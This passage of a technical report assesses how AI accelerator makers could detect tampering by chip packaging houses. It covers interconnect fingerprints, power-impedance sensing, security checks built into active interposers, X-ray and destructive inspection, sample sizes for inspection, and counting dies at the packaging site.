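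MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, helped to fund the original work and now has a patent on it. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), granted on 23 June, covers a chiplet that requests a signal from its neighbour, measures it, and uses the first measurement as the baseline for later ones. The published application, *Delay-Based PUF for Chiplet Interconnects* (2023), adds that the measuring chiplet could block communication with a neighbour that fails the check. A related patent document, *Unified Multi-Die Physical Unclonable Function*, describes sending one signal through two dies and the interposer to produce a single response for the whole device. These documents are not evidence that the method works on an accelerator, but a company that wanted to use it might need a licence.

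In an accelerator, this method could be most useful for checking memory. An HBM stack has no key, and anyone can copy its serial number. A GPU could write a known pattern to the stack, read it back and time the signals on the data lines. If the sending transistors dominate the fingerprint here too, a replacement stack would give a different reading even if it returned the right serial number. Nobody appears to have tried this on HBM. A legitimate repair that moves a signal to a spare line would also change the fingerprint, so somebody would have to authorise a new enrolment.

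### Shaking the power supply

Timing works only on wires that reach the measuring die. *ChipletQuake* avoids this limitation by using the power supply, which all the dies share. Current reaches them from regulators on the circuit board, through the substrate and the interposer, and then through a grid of metal on each die. The impedance of this network is

Z(f) = ΔV(f) / ΔI(f)

where ΔI is a variation in current at frequency f and ΔV is the resulting variation in voltage. At low frequencies the circuit board mostly determines the impedance, and at high frequencies the interposer and the dies do. Extra transistors and metal add capacitance even when they are doing nothing, so the measurement might reveal a circuit that is waiting for a signal to wake it up.

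Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, put the whole measuring system on one trusted die. It works as follows.

1. The die switches chains of simple gates on and off at a chosen frequency, drawing bursts of current.
2. Sensors on the same die send a signal down a line of gates and record how far it gets in a fixed time. The signal travels more slowly when the voltage dips.
3. The die repeats this at other frequencies to build up a profile.
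4. The die or a remote verifier compares the profile with one recorded earlier from a package known to be good.

They tested the system on another AMD FPGA, which has three programmable dies and high-bandwidth memory. They put the sensors in the first die and made four kinds of change elsewhere.

| What they changed | Measurements per set | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit in the next die: encryption, a Fourier transform or a small neural network | 500 | A different profile for each |
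| The number of interposer wires in use between the two dies: 129 or 133 | 1,000 | The sensors detected the difference |
| The routing of one circuit in the farthest die | 500 | The sensors detected the difference |
| A hidden circuit added to the encryption design to leak its key | 500 | A clear difference, while two clean sets matched |

The last result is impressive, because the hidden circuit was small and the method is meant to find such circuits before anything activates them. But the statistics need some care. Monfared and colleagues count two sets of measurements as different if |t| is greater than 4.5, where

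t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is the average of a set, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of measurements in it. With 1,000 measurements in each set, the averages need to differ by only 4.5 × √(2/1000), or about 0.2, standard deviations to exceed the threshold. With enough measurements, any real difference will exceed it, even one with a harmless cause.

Two untampered packages always differ slightly. The paper describes tests on a single FPGA, so the reference and the altered version seem to have come from the same piece of hardware. The results show that the method can detect a change in one device, but not that it could distinguish tampering from the ordinary variation between packages. A buyer without a trustworthy reference for their exact package would need it to do that.

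Monfared and colleagues made all of the changes by reprogramming the FPGA, without physically altering the interposer. Using four more of the interposer's wires also meant connecting circuits at both ends, so the sensors may have been detecting those circuits. None of the four experiments altered the memory stacks or added a die.

Even so, this looks like the most promising method so far for finding an added die that never responds to messages. A whole die would probably disturb the power network much more than a small hidden circuit does, unless the attacker gave it a separate supply, which would need more wiring. A GPU might be able to draw the bursts of current with its own arithmetic units. It would have to measure while the rest of the package was quiet, because a working accelerator produces a lot of electrical noise.

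Monfared and colleagues also suggest defending against replay of an old profile by having the verifier choose at random which load circuits, sensors and frequencies to use each time. But every combination needs its own reference, so somebody would have to record many profiles while the package was still trustworthy.

### Races across a reconfigurable interposer

InterPUF, the design by Tashdid and colleagues, builds the measurement into a reconfigurable interposer that routes signals through a grid of small switches. To produce one bit, a controller sends signals along two neighbouring routes that should take equally long, and a circuit at the end records which signal arrives first, which depends on manufacturing variation. The controller repeats each comparison several times, discards those with inconsistent results, and hashes the remaining bits into a fingerprint. The dies then use multi-party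 computation to prove their identities against this fingerprint.

The method also includes a self-check that needs no outside reference. Each switch along a route has a slow setting and a fast one. The controller sets every switch on both routes to slow and runs the race. It then changes the switches on the losing route to fast, one at a time, until that route reliably wins. The number of changes, called Z*, measures how far behind the route was.

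As an example with invented numbers, suppose each change saves 2 picoseconds. A route that was 5 picoseconds behind would need three changes. If somebody had added a hidden 20-picosecond detour, the route would need 13. If most pairs of routes in the same interposer needed between one and four, that route would stand out even if nobody had measured the package before.

This is a good idea, but it has two weaknesses if the packaging house is the attacker. A change that slows every route equally also shifts the average, so no route stands out. The controller that runs the check is also part of the interposer, so a packaging house that makes the interposer, as TSMC does, could build a controller that always reports success. Tashdid and colleagues include a dishonest interposer maker in their threat model but don't explain how to authenticate the controller.

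All the results come from circuit synthesis and simulation. The interposer circuits added 0.05% to 0.23% to the area of five test designs, and a round of races took six clock cycles, or about 2 nanoseconds. In simulations of five chips, the bits were 98.2% reliable, and two chips differed in 46% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%. But the simulation software generates the manufacturing variation, so these results can't show that a real interposer varies enough, or stays stable enough, to work. Tashdid and colleagues say they haven't yet built an FPGA or silicon prototype.

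If 98.2% is the chance that each bit comes out the same twice, all 256 bits of a fingerprint would match only about 1% of the time (0.982²⁵⁶). Since a single wrong bit changes the hash completely, the scheme depends heavily on discarding unstable races or correcting errors.

Current accelerators couldn't use InterPUF anyway, because the bridges and interposers described earlier have fixed wiring.

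### When somebody records the reference

A die can receive a certified key at wafer test, before it reaches the packaging house. But the packaging house, which is the company under suspicion, makes the connections between dies, so it always acts before anyone can measure them.

Repeating a delay measurement can reveal only changes made after the first measurement. Suppose a packaging house bonds a substitute memory stack on Monday, and the GPU stores its first measurement of the wire delays at final test on Wednesday. A customer's data centre repeats the measurement in June. Nothing has changed since Wednesday, so the difference is about 68 picoseconds, using the figure from the FPGAs, and the package passes, as it would in every later check. If somebody had instead managed to replace the stack on Thursday, the difference would be several hundred picoseconds and the package would fail.

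| Step | What the trusted die can measure | Would a later check reveal an alteration made at this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Only itself | No |
| Bonding | The connections, for the first time | No |
| Resin, substrate and lid | The same connections, perhaps shifted slightly by heat and stress | No |
| Final test and enrolment | The reference | Only if it happens after enrolment |
| Shipping and storage | Nothing while the power is off | Yes, at the next start |
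| Use in a data centre | The connections, at every boot or more often | Yes, if the change is large enough |

All the proposals have this problem. Deric and Holcomb assume an initial enrolment by a trusted die, MITRE's patent makes the first measurement the baseline, and ChipletQuake needs a stored profile from a good package. InterPUF's signed enrolment records would make it hard to falsify the measurements, but a packaging house that alters the package before enrolment has no need to falsify them, because an accurate, properly signed measurement of the altered package becomes the baseline.

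Sending one of the designer's employees to supervise enrolment wouldn't help much either, for the same reason. The employee could confirm that the measurement was genuine but would have nothing to compare it with.

Enrolment protects against everyone who handles the package afterwards, possibly including a second packaging company. When TSMC bonds the dies and a contractor attaches the module to its substrate, TSMC could take the reference measurement before handing over the module, if its test equipment can power the dies at that stage. The contractor could then not swap a die without changing the fingerprint. Someone would first have to measure how much the heat of the later steps changes the fingerprint of an untampered module. Under a turnkey arrangement, one company does both steps, so there is no handover at which to measure.

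### Finding alterations that came before enrolment

The designer doesn't have to rely entirely on an earlier measurement. It specified the length of each wire and the circuits at its ends, so it can predict roughly how long a signal should take.

Deric and Holcomb's data give an idea of how precise such a prediction might be. They modelled each delay as the sum of four effects, one for the device as a whole and three for the wire's position. Across 5,760 delays from 20 devices, the model's errors had a standard deviation of 7.3 picoseconds. A five-millimetre detour to a hidden chip, the example used earlier for memory wiring, would add at least 35 picoseconds, almost five standard deviations, before counting any delay in the chip itself. A delay that large would stand out even in a package nobody had measured before. It should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic rejection, because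 an accelerator has many thousands of wires and a few untampered ones will be unusually slow.

The model can't fully replace a reference. Deric and Holcomb fitted it to real devices instead of deriving it from drawings, so a designer would still need some trusted packages. The model also adjusts for the overall speed of each device, which would hide a change that slowed every wire equally.

More importantly, comparing measurements with predictions from the design can't detect a die swapped for another of the same design. A reject from the scrap bin, for example, would have delays that look normal. The designer has to catch such a swap with the enrolled keys and manifest described earlier.

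Comparing many packages can reveal smaller changes. Suppose a hidden circuit adds 10 picoseconds to one wire. In a single package, this is only 1.4 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. But if a designer averages that wire's delay over 100 packages from one site and 100 from another, the uncertainty in the difference falls to

7.3 × √(2/100) ≈ 1 picosecond

and a 10-picosecond change at one site becomes obvious. The designer would still have to rule out innocent causes, such as a different batch of interposers.

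Comparison also works when a packaging house alters only a few packages in a large order, if the change is large enough to make each one an outlier. It fails when the packaging house alters every package and there is no second source, because there are then no unaltered packages to compare against. A designer with a single supplier could instead pick a few finished packages at random, have a laboratory check them by X-ray and under a microscope, and use their measurements as the standard for the rest. It is unknown whether the same approach would work for power impedance. To find out, somebody would need to repeat the ChipletQuake experiments on a few dozen unaltered packages and see how much they differ.

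All of this requires the designer to have the individual delays, not just a pass or fail result from inside the package. However, Deric and Holcomb assume in their security argument that only the receiving die has access to the delays, since an attacker who learned them could try to tune a replacement to match. The measuring die should therefore encrypt its readings for the designer. It should also sign them, together with a fresh nonce, using a key certified at wafer test, because the packaging house could otherwise replace the measuring die as well.

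## Building security checks into the interposer

Measuring wires and power can reveal tampering with a package, but it doesn't limit what an undetected bad die can do. Research groups at New York University and Texas A&M University propose an active interposer that carries all traffic between the dies and blocks any request that breaks security rules. A trusted plant would make the interposer, and the dies on top could come from anyone.

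### Why not a separate security chiplet?

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the groups' work and gives two reasons why a security chiplet isn't enough. The chiplet receives only the messages that the network between the dies delivers to it, so a malicious die can misbehave elsewhere in the package. The chiplet may also be compromised if an untrusted foundry makes it.

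The second reason is weaker, because a trusted plant could make the security chiplet too. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) considers this option, with a passive interposer that would route all traffic through the security chiplet, but warns that this could limit bandwidth. A longer paper, *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), adds that the designer would then need trusted manufacturing for two parts instead of one. An active interposer avoids the bottleneck by putting a check at each connection. It is also harder to leave out than a security chiplet, since the dies can't communicate without some kind of interposer.

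The proposal is a form of split manufacturing, in which different plants make different parts of a product so that no single foundry has the whole design. A foundry that makes only the dies doesn't know how the interposer connects them, which makes it harder to work out what to copy or sabotage. The split also saves money. Trusted plants rarely offer the newest processes, but an interposer can use an old one, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, while the dies use the latest.

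Hiding the wiring doesn't work against a packaging house, because it receives both the dies and the interposer. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes split manufacturing as a process in which a trusted foundry assembles the parts at the end.

### One forbidden write

The 2020 design has 64 small Arm processor cores in four chiplets, which share four memory chiplets. In front of each memory, the interposer contains a transaction monitor with a list of policies. Each policy names a core, a range of addresses, and whether the core may read, write or both. To save space, the monitor stores the range as an address A and a mask M, and calculates the two ends bit by bit:

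lowest = A ∧ ¬M, highest = A ∨ M

In one simulated attack, the cores split a calculation, and core 2 tries to overwrite core 1's result at address 0x40020070.

1. The interposer labels the request as coming from core 2. The label depends on which connection the request arrives through, so core 2 can't pose as core 1.
2. The interposer carries the request to the monitor in front of the memory.
3. The monitor compares the address with core 2's policies. They allow 0x40020000 to 0x4002006C and 0x40020074 to 0x40020FFF, which leaves a gap at 0x40020070.
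4. Since no policy allows the write, the monitor drops it before it reaches the memory.
5. Core 2 receives a generic error message, and a trusted processor inside the interposer receives an alert.

The error is the same whether the address is protected or simply unused, so an attacker learns little by probing.

The monitor can also block particular values, for example to stop a core from writing a secret key into shared memory. That protection looks easy to evade, because a malicious core could flip every bit of the key first so that the value no longer matches the policy.

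Larger processors keep copies of memory in caches and exchange cache coherence messages to keep those copies consistent. Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, found that these messages can leak data. In the protocol they studied, a core that wants to write to a block of memory first requests exclusive ownership, and the system may broadcast that request to every chiplet. A malicious program can therefore request addresses in a pattern that a hidden circuit on another chiplet reads as a message. In simulation, this leaked 128 bits, enough for an encryption key, in 29 microseconds. Neither the program nor the circuit broke a memory access rule, so a transaction monitor would not have stopped the leak.

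Chacon and colleagues place a coherence message checker wherever a chiplet or memory controller connects to the interposer's network. The checker's table divides 4 gigabytes of memory into 64 regions and gives each chiplet two bits per region: 00 for no access, 01 for read-only access, and 11 for read and write access.

In this system, the forbidden write would begin as a request to own the block containing 0x40020070. The checker at the chiplet's connection would confirm that the message type was valid and that the core number belonged to that chiplet. The top bits of the address would then select region 16, counting from zero. If the chiplet's entry for that region were 00 or 01, the checker would raise an alarm and halt the whole system. If it were 11, the request would continue to the memory controller, where a second checker would prevent the leak by keeping any broadcast away from chiplets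 with no access to region 16.

The coherence checker is much coarser than the transaction monitor because each of its regions is 64 megabytes. Core 2's own results would probably be in region 16 too, so the checker would allow the forbidden write. Adding a transaction monitor might not help, because caches return data to memory in 64-byte blocks, and the block containing core 1's result also contains some of core 2's results. Software would have to put each chiplet's data in its own regions. Both groups left the software that sets the permissions to others or to future work.

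Halting is a safe response to a violation, but it lets a malicious chiplet easily stop the whole package. Chacon and colleagues note that isolating only that chiplet would require significant changes to the coherence protocol.

### What the checks cost

The review's main performance figure, an average slowdown of about 4%, comes from Chacon and colleagues' simulation of a 64-core system. Programs that found most of their data in the caches barely slowed down. The speech-recognition program sphinx3 slowed down the most, by 27%, and missed the cache 68% of the time. When two programs ran together, they ranged from 5% slower to 6% faster, with the speedups coming from bandwidth freed by filtering out broadcasts. The later journal version, *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems*, reports that the overhead falls as the system and its memory grow.

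However, these 2021 tests ran only one or two programs at a time, on one or two of the 64 cores. An AI accelerator tends to keep most of its processors and memory links busy, so the sphinx3 result may be a better guide than the average.

Williams and colleagues also report that the secured design needs 18.5% less silicon area and 3.2% less total power. Both figures come from *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs and Study of RISC-V Architecture* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which compares a secured active interposer with an unsecured passive one. The area saving comes from moving the network and voltage regulators off separate chiplets and into the interposer, not from the security checks. Williams and colleagues misstate the power figure, because the 3.2% reduction in Park and colleagues' results applies to the interposer alone. The whole system's current falls from 9.687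 to 9.605 amperes at 0.9 volts, so its power falls from about 8.72 to 8.64 watts, or 0.8%.

| Source | Baseline | Secured active interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Chacon and colleagues | The same system without checkers | 4% slower on average, 27% at worst |
| Park and colleagues | A passive interposer without security | 18.5% less area, 0.8% less system power |
| Park and colleagues | An active interposer without security | 2.5 times the interposer power, about 1% more system power |
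| Nabeel and colleagues (2020) | An active interposer without security | 13% more power, 9% more circuit area, 1% longer delay |

The last two rows are the fairest measure of the overhead that security adds. Nabeel and colleagues' percentages are higher partly because their cores are tiny and the whole system uses only 0.3 watts. Their design has room for 16 address policies and 16 data policies per monitor, and doubling the number of policies roughly doubles most of the overhead. All these figures come from simulation and chip-design software, not from a manufactured chip.

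### If the packaging house is dishonest

Building security checks into the interposer addresses a threat almost opposite to that of a dishonest packaging house. Nabeel and colleagues assume that the dies may be malicious but that a trusted party assembles the package, and Park and colleagues require the same. Chacon and colleagues say that only the interposer needs trusted manufacturing, but don't discuss who mounts it.

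If the packaging house mounts the genuine interposer but swaps a die, the false die gets the label and permissions of the die it replaced, because the interposer assigns labels by position. If it replaced a minor chiplet with access to one region of memory, the damage would be limited to that region, but a false GPU die could do everything the genuine one was allowed to do.

A false memory stack is worse, because the monitor protects the memory from the processors but doesn't protect the processors from the memory. The stack would still receive all the data written to it. Nabeel and colleagues suggest keeping error-correcting codes in a separate trusted memory so that the interposer could detect altered data. Williams and colleagues call such codes cryptographic, but the codes use no secret key, and a malicious stack could alter data in ways that leave the code unchanged. Nabeel and colleagues'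 example would also need 50% more memory.

A genuine interposer makes rewiring harder because the trusted plant manufactures the lines between the dies. To rewire the dies, the packaging house would have to add something between the interposer and a die, or replace the interposer.

Replacing the interposer with an imitation would defeat the whole scheme. The imitation could carry the same signals and approve every request. Like a bypassed security die, it would pass ordinary tests, and it could enforce the rules during stricter ones and ignore them later. The attacker would need enough of the interposer's layout to match the connections, and a foundry with an old process. Using an old process makes trusted manufacturing affordable, but it does the same for forgery, and many more plants could produce a 65-nanometre interposer than a modern GPU die.

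The interposer therefore has to prove its identity too. An active interposer has transistors, so it could hold a private key that the trusted plant certified before shipping. The compute dies could then stay disabled until the interposer had answered a challenge, with the same precautions against relaying as between any two dies. None of these designs includes such a step, and Williams and colleagues leave secure boot to future work. A fingerprint like InterPUF's could also authenticate the interposer. Its delay circuits are all inside the interposer, so the trusted plant might be able to enrol the fingerprint before the interposer reached the packaging house, if the interposer could generate the test signals without any dies attached.

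The alternative is to have a trusted company assemble the package, as Nabeel and colleagues assume. They have in mind government agencies that build small numbers of systems. That seems realistic for a few thousand packages, but not for the tens of millions of accelerators that manufacturers expect to ship each year.

### Bridges and memory bandwidth

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI hardware. Language models move large amounts of data between chiplets in predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet could use to steal a model's weights or work out its structure. The paper calls the weaknesses of accelerators built from several vendors' chiplets a critical and unaddressed gap. But it reports no tests on an accelerator, and its performance figures come from the earlier work on general-purpose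 processors.

Size is one obstacle. Park and colleagues' interposer covers 95 square millimetres, whereas TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) describes packages now in volume production with interposers of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,500 square millimetres. A trusted older plant would struggle to make a single piece of silicon that large, and even TSMC switches to bridges at such sizes. Adding transistors would be a smaller obstacle if they were sparse. In older calculations that Gu, Li and colleagues cite, making 1% of an interposer active lowers its yield from 94.1% to 93.9% at the highest defect rate considered, while making all of it active lowers the yield to 61.5%.

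Small active bridges would avoid the size problem. Nabeel and colleagues mention Intel's EMIB as a way to confine the security circuits to a small chip. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Version of EMIB is ‘LSI’* reported that TSMC would let designers choose between active and passive bridges, and *ISSCC 2026*, a conference roundup by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), covers an active version. Park and colleagues' 65-nanometre process can also make wires 0.4 micrometres wide, within the range that bridges need. But each bridge could check only the traffic that crossed it, and each would need its own key.

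Bandwidth is a much bigger obstacle. Chacon and colleagues' interposer runs at 250 megahertz, and its wider links carry 128 bits per clock cycle:

128 × 250 million / 8 = 4 gigabytes per second

One HBM3E stack delivers 1.2 terabytes per second, 300 times as much. The checker needs to examine only the requests, not all the data. If each request fetched 64 bytes, a stack would receive about 19 billion requests per second. A checker that handled one per cycle could process 250 million per second, so each stack would need about 75 checkers, and a B200 would need about 600. The checkers are small enough to make this conceivable, but the interposer would also have to receive and retransmit every high-speed memory signal.

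Park and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the busiest connections unchecked. Their design wires each processor chiplet directly to its cache chiplet, and only requests to the external memory pass through the monitors. An accelerator designer would be tempted to do the same with HBM, but then the interposer would not protect the memory stacks.

Checking HBM traffic might not achieve much. Commands to a stack specify rows and columns of memory, but not which program or core made the request, and they all come from the memory controllers on the GPU die beside the stack. The monitor therefore could not apply different rules to different programs or cores.

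Security checks are better suited to the slower control connections, which are also the easiest to tamper with. A link at the speed of UCIe's sideband carries 0.1 gigabytes per second, one-fortieth of what a single checked link in Chacon and colleagues' design can handle. An active bridge could check firmware transfers and management commands, or hold a compute die in reset until a security die sends a signed approval. The compute die would still have to authenticate the bridge, because the packaging house mounts it too.

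## Inspection, die counts and custody records at the packaging site

Certificates, delay measurements and active interposers all depend on electrical signals from parts that the packaging house has mounted. A designer can also look inside a finished package with X-rays or a microscope, and count the dies that enter and leave the packaging site. These checks work even on a hidden part that never responds to a message. Their weakness is that the packaging house usually owns the X-ray machine and keeps the count.

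### What X-rays can show

X-ray tomography combines X-ray images of a part, taken from many angles, into a three-dimensional image. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*, the technique is moving from research into mainstream chip production because one bad joint can ruin a complex, expensive package.

Image sharpness depends partly on the size of the spot that emits the X-rays. 3D InCites' *Revealing the Invisible* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the finest visible detail is about half the width of the spot. A large package also needs room to rotate, so it can't sit close to the source, which reduces the magnification.

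Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned an NVIDIA P100, a 2016 GPU that TSMC packaged with CoWoS. Even their best scan, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, didn't show the wiring layers in the interposer under the dies' solder joints. They advise inspecting a feature for defects only if it is at least two to three times larger than the resolution. At that resolution, wires would have to be at least 1.4 micrometres wide, but the lines in a B200's silicon bridges are less than one micrometre wide.

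Better machines help only a little. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report that commercial tomography tools have resolutions of 0.3 to 1 micrometre, and conclude that the industry has no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging below 0.5 micrometres. Packages are also harder to image than bare chips because tightly packed parts overlap in the image and scattered X-rays add noise (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Compatibility of Advanced IC Packages to X-ray Based Physical Inspection*).

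Detailed scans are slow as well. If each pixel covers 0.7 micrometres and the detector is 4,000 pixels wide, one scan covers a square 2.8 millimetres on each side, and an interposer of 2,700 square millimetres needs about 340 scans. If each scan took an hour, one package would occupy the machine for about two weeks.

A scanner on a production line has to be much faster and therefore coarser. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated one that took ten one-second exposures of a small region, with a resolution of about 7 micrometres. That would be enough to find most unexpected dies. Silicon absorbs few X-rays, but an added die needs solder joints and metal wiring, which would appear where the drawings have none. The inspector needs the drawings to distinguish an added die from the bridges and capacitors legitimately buried in a CoWoS-L package.

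X-rays are poor at detecting a substitute die with the same size and joints as the original, because the circuits that make it different are far too small to resolve. They could reveal a cruder substitution, such as a memory stack with the wrong number of layers.

Whether a scan can reveal altered wiring depends on where the wire runs. Lines in a silicon bridge are too fine to see, but a good laboratory scan should show the coarser copper in the moulded layer and the substrate. To keep wires visible to a machine with 0.5-micrometre resolution, for example, Yahyaei and colleagues suggest spacing them at least 1.5 micrometres apart, centre to centre. Reset and firmware lines don't need the finest wiring, so a designer could put them in the coarse layers, where an inspector can follow them from end to end. This looks like a cheap and useful precaution for the lines most exposed to tampering.

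A synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, can produce much sharper X-ray images. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, achieved with the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, and presents the method as a way to confirm that nobody has altered a chip. The method could settle a dispute about a few suspicious parts, but packaging lines can't send their output to a synchrotron.

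Fonseca and colleagues, at the US standards agency NIST, have achieved some of this in an ordinary laboratory. They imaged wires 160 nanometres wide in a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres. The scan took just over ten hours, though they calculate that two would have been enough. They first had to thin the chip to 3.3 micrometres of circuitry and 8.6 of silicon, which destroyed the part. Even at the two-hour rate, scanning one square millimetre of circuitry that thick would take about 5,500 hours, or 230 days.

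### Ultrasound and opened samples

Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into a part, usually through water, and records the echoes. Air gaps reflect sound strongly, so the method is good for finding cracks and places where resin has come loose. It might also reveal that someone removed and replaced a component, if the work left voids in the resin.

The detail is limited by the wavelength:

λ = v / f

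where *v* is the speed of sound and *f* is the frequency. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so at 100 megahertz the wavelength is 84 micrometres. Higher frequencies give a sharper image but don't penetrate as far. The method can't resolve wiring or distinguish two dies of the same shape. A lid and a stack of nine memory dies also produce many overlapping echoes, so the best time for an acoustic scan is before the lid goes on.

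Inspectors could also use an infrared camera at that stage, because silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) proposes inspecting chips this way without removing them from their circuit boards. An infrared image wouldn't show individual transistors in a modern GPU, but it might show how the large blocks are arranged, which would expose a die of a different design.

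Only opening a package gives strong evidence about everything in it. An analyst removes the lid, separates the dies, and images the circuits layer by layer with an electron microscope. Comparing the images with the designer's layout can reveal an added die, a die of another design, or a rerouted wire. The comparison can't distinguish a good die from a reject of the same design, because their layouts match.

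Opening a package can also damage the evidence. *3D X-ray Microscopy* (Johnson, Chou and Kuo, 2013), an early paper from Zeiss and TSMC, warned that cutting through a package could hide the cause of a fault by introducing debris or damaging soft layers.

In 2021, Mark Tehranipoor described a quicker method that thins a die from behind and images it without taking every layer apart. Tech Design Forum reported that the process took around 30 hours and that he hoped to cut this to 10. A B200 has 74 dies, so imaging them all on one machine at 30 hours each would take three months, even if every die were as small as the chips he had in mind. The images must also be compared with each maker's layout, and NVIDIA probably doesn't have the one for SK hynix's memory. Tehranipoor suggested that independent "provers" could receive the layouts confidentially and make the comparison, which would suit this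 situation well.

| Method | Finest detail in a lidded 2.5D package | Time per package | Does the part survive? | Extra die | Different die with the same joints | Changed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-line X-ray | About 7 micrometres, in simulation | Probably minutes | Yes | Probably | No | Only very coarse routes |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | About 0.7 micrometres, over a small area | Days to weeks for the whole package | Usually | Yes | Rarely | Coarse copper and substrate, but not bridges |
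| Acoustic microscopy | Tens of micrometres at best | Probably minutes | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Opening and electron microscopy | Nanometres | Days to weeks | No | Yes | Yes, if the design differs | Yes, with the layout |

There appears to be no published measurement of how often any of these methods detects a deliberately altered 2.5D package. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) cites work that used electron microscopy to find malicious circuits in individual chips. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated a defective solder joint to see whether an image would distinguish it from good ones, but an attacker would presumably make good joints. The detection rates in the sampling calculations below are therefore assumptions.

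### How many packages to inspect

Because thorough inspection takes days to weeks per device, companies apply it only to small samples, as Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, point out. If a share *p* of all packages is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

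For 95% confidence, P has to reach 0.95, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 299 packages if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The required sample grows about tenfold each time the altered share falls tenfold.

An inspection may also miss an altered package. If it detects a share *q* of the altered packages it examines, *pq* replaces *p* in both formulas.

| Share altered | Perfect inspection | Inspection that finds 80% | Inspection that finds 50% |
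|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

A larger sample can therefore compensate for a mediocre inspection method, but only if the method's misses are random. An X-ray can't detect a die swapped for another with the same joints, so *q* is zero for that attack and no sample is large enough.

If an X-ray inspection wrongly flagged 1% of good packages, a sample of 2,995 would produce about 30 false alarms, and somebody might have to destroy each of those packages to find out why it was flagged.

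Opening 299 packages from a lot of 10,000 for destructive inspection would destroy 3% of production, more than a factory with 98% assembly yield already loses. Imaging only the two GPU dies in each of the 299, at 30 hours per die, would take one machine just over two years. Detecting an altered share of 0.1% in the same lot would mean opening about 2,590 packages, which no manufacturer would accept. That number is slightly lower than 2,995 because each package opened leaves fewer unexamined.

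A sensible compromise is to X-ray every package at low resolution to look for extra dies, and to open a few dozen to look for altered bridges and dies of the wrong design. Inspecting every unit is plausible. Yahyaei and colleagues mention that critical uses such as cars can require physical inspection of every unit, at volumes of about a million a year, although accelerators are larger and harder to scan. Electrical fingerprints could provide a middle tier between the X-rays and the opened samples. Thummala and colleagues propose using power measurements this way for simple microcontrollers. They train their software only on measurements of good devices, so it doesn't need examples of every attack.

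### An attacker with one customer in mind

These sample sizes assume that the altered packages are spread at random, but an attacker may target only one customer. Suppose the packaging house makes 10,000 packages, sends 500 of them to a particular AI company, and alters 50 of those 500. The altered share is 0.5% of all production, and a random sample of 299 has a 78% chance of including an altered package. Within that customer's shipment the share is 10%, so the customer would have a 95% chance of finding one by inspecting 29 of its own packages at random.

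Stealing a model might require only one altered accelerator, in which case sampling is nearly useless. A random sample of 299 from 10,000 accelerators would include the altered one about 3% of the time.

The designer can make this attack much harder by not telling the packaging house where each package will go. If packages are assigned to customers at random after assembly, the attacker can't target a particular customer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one altered package into a shipment that takes 5% of production, the attacker would need to alter 59 packages. Inspecting a sample of 299 would then have an 83% chance of catching at least one altered package. Random assignment costs almost nothing when many customers buy the same product, but it doesn't work for a package built specially for one buyer.

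The packaging house also must not know in advance which packages the inspectors will open. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends combining destructive inspection with "cut-and-choose", a method from cryptography. The manufacturer delivers the whole batch, then the customer picks some packages at random to destroy and uses the rest only if those samples pass. If the packaging house supplied the samples instead, it could supply good ones.

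The timing of the inspection matters for the same reason. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* describes a gap between "time of check" and "time of use" that affects every method of inspecting chips. Someone could alter a package after it passes an X-ray at the factory gate and before it reaches the data centre. It is better to draw samples at the customer's loading dock, after the last company with the skill to alter a package has finished with it.

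If the packaging house runs the X-ray machine, it could submit an old image of a good package. The designer should collect the raw images and have an independent laboratory rescan a few of the packages. Solder joints contain small, irregular bubbles, so two images of the same package should match in details that would be difficult to fake. Somebody would have to test how reliably this works on packages with tens of thousands of joints.

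### Counting the dies

Inspection finds packages with the wrong contents, whereas a count finds dies that have gone missing. For each type of die, the numbers have to satisfy

received = in good packages + in scrapped packages + rejected loose + still in stock

Suppose a factory starts 10,000 packages like the B200, with two GPU dies and eight memory stacks in each, and 98% survive assembly. Ignoring loose rejects and stock, the count should look like this:

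| | Packages | GPU dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 10,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Good | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| Scrapped | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |

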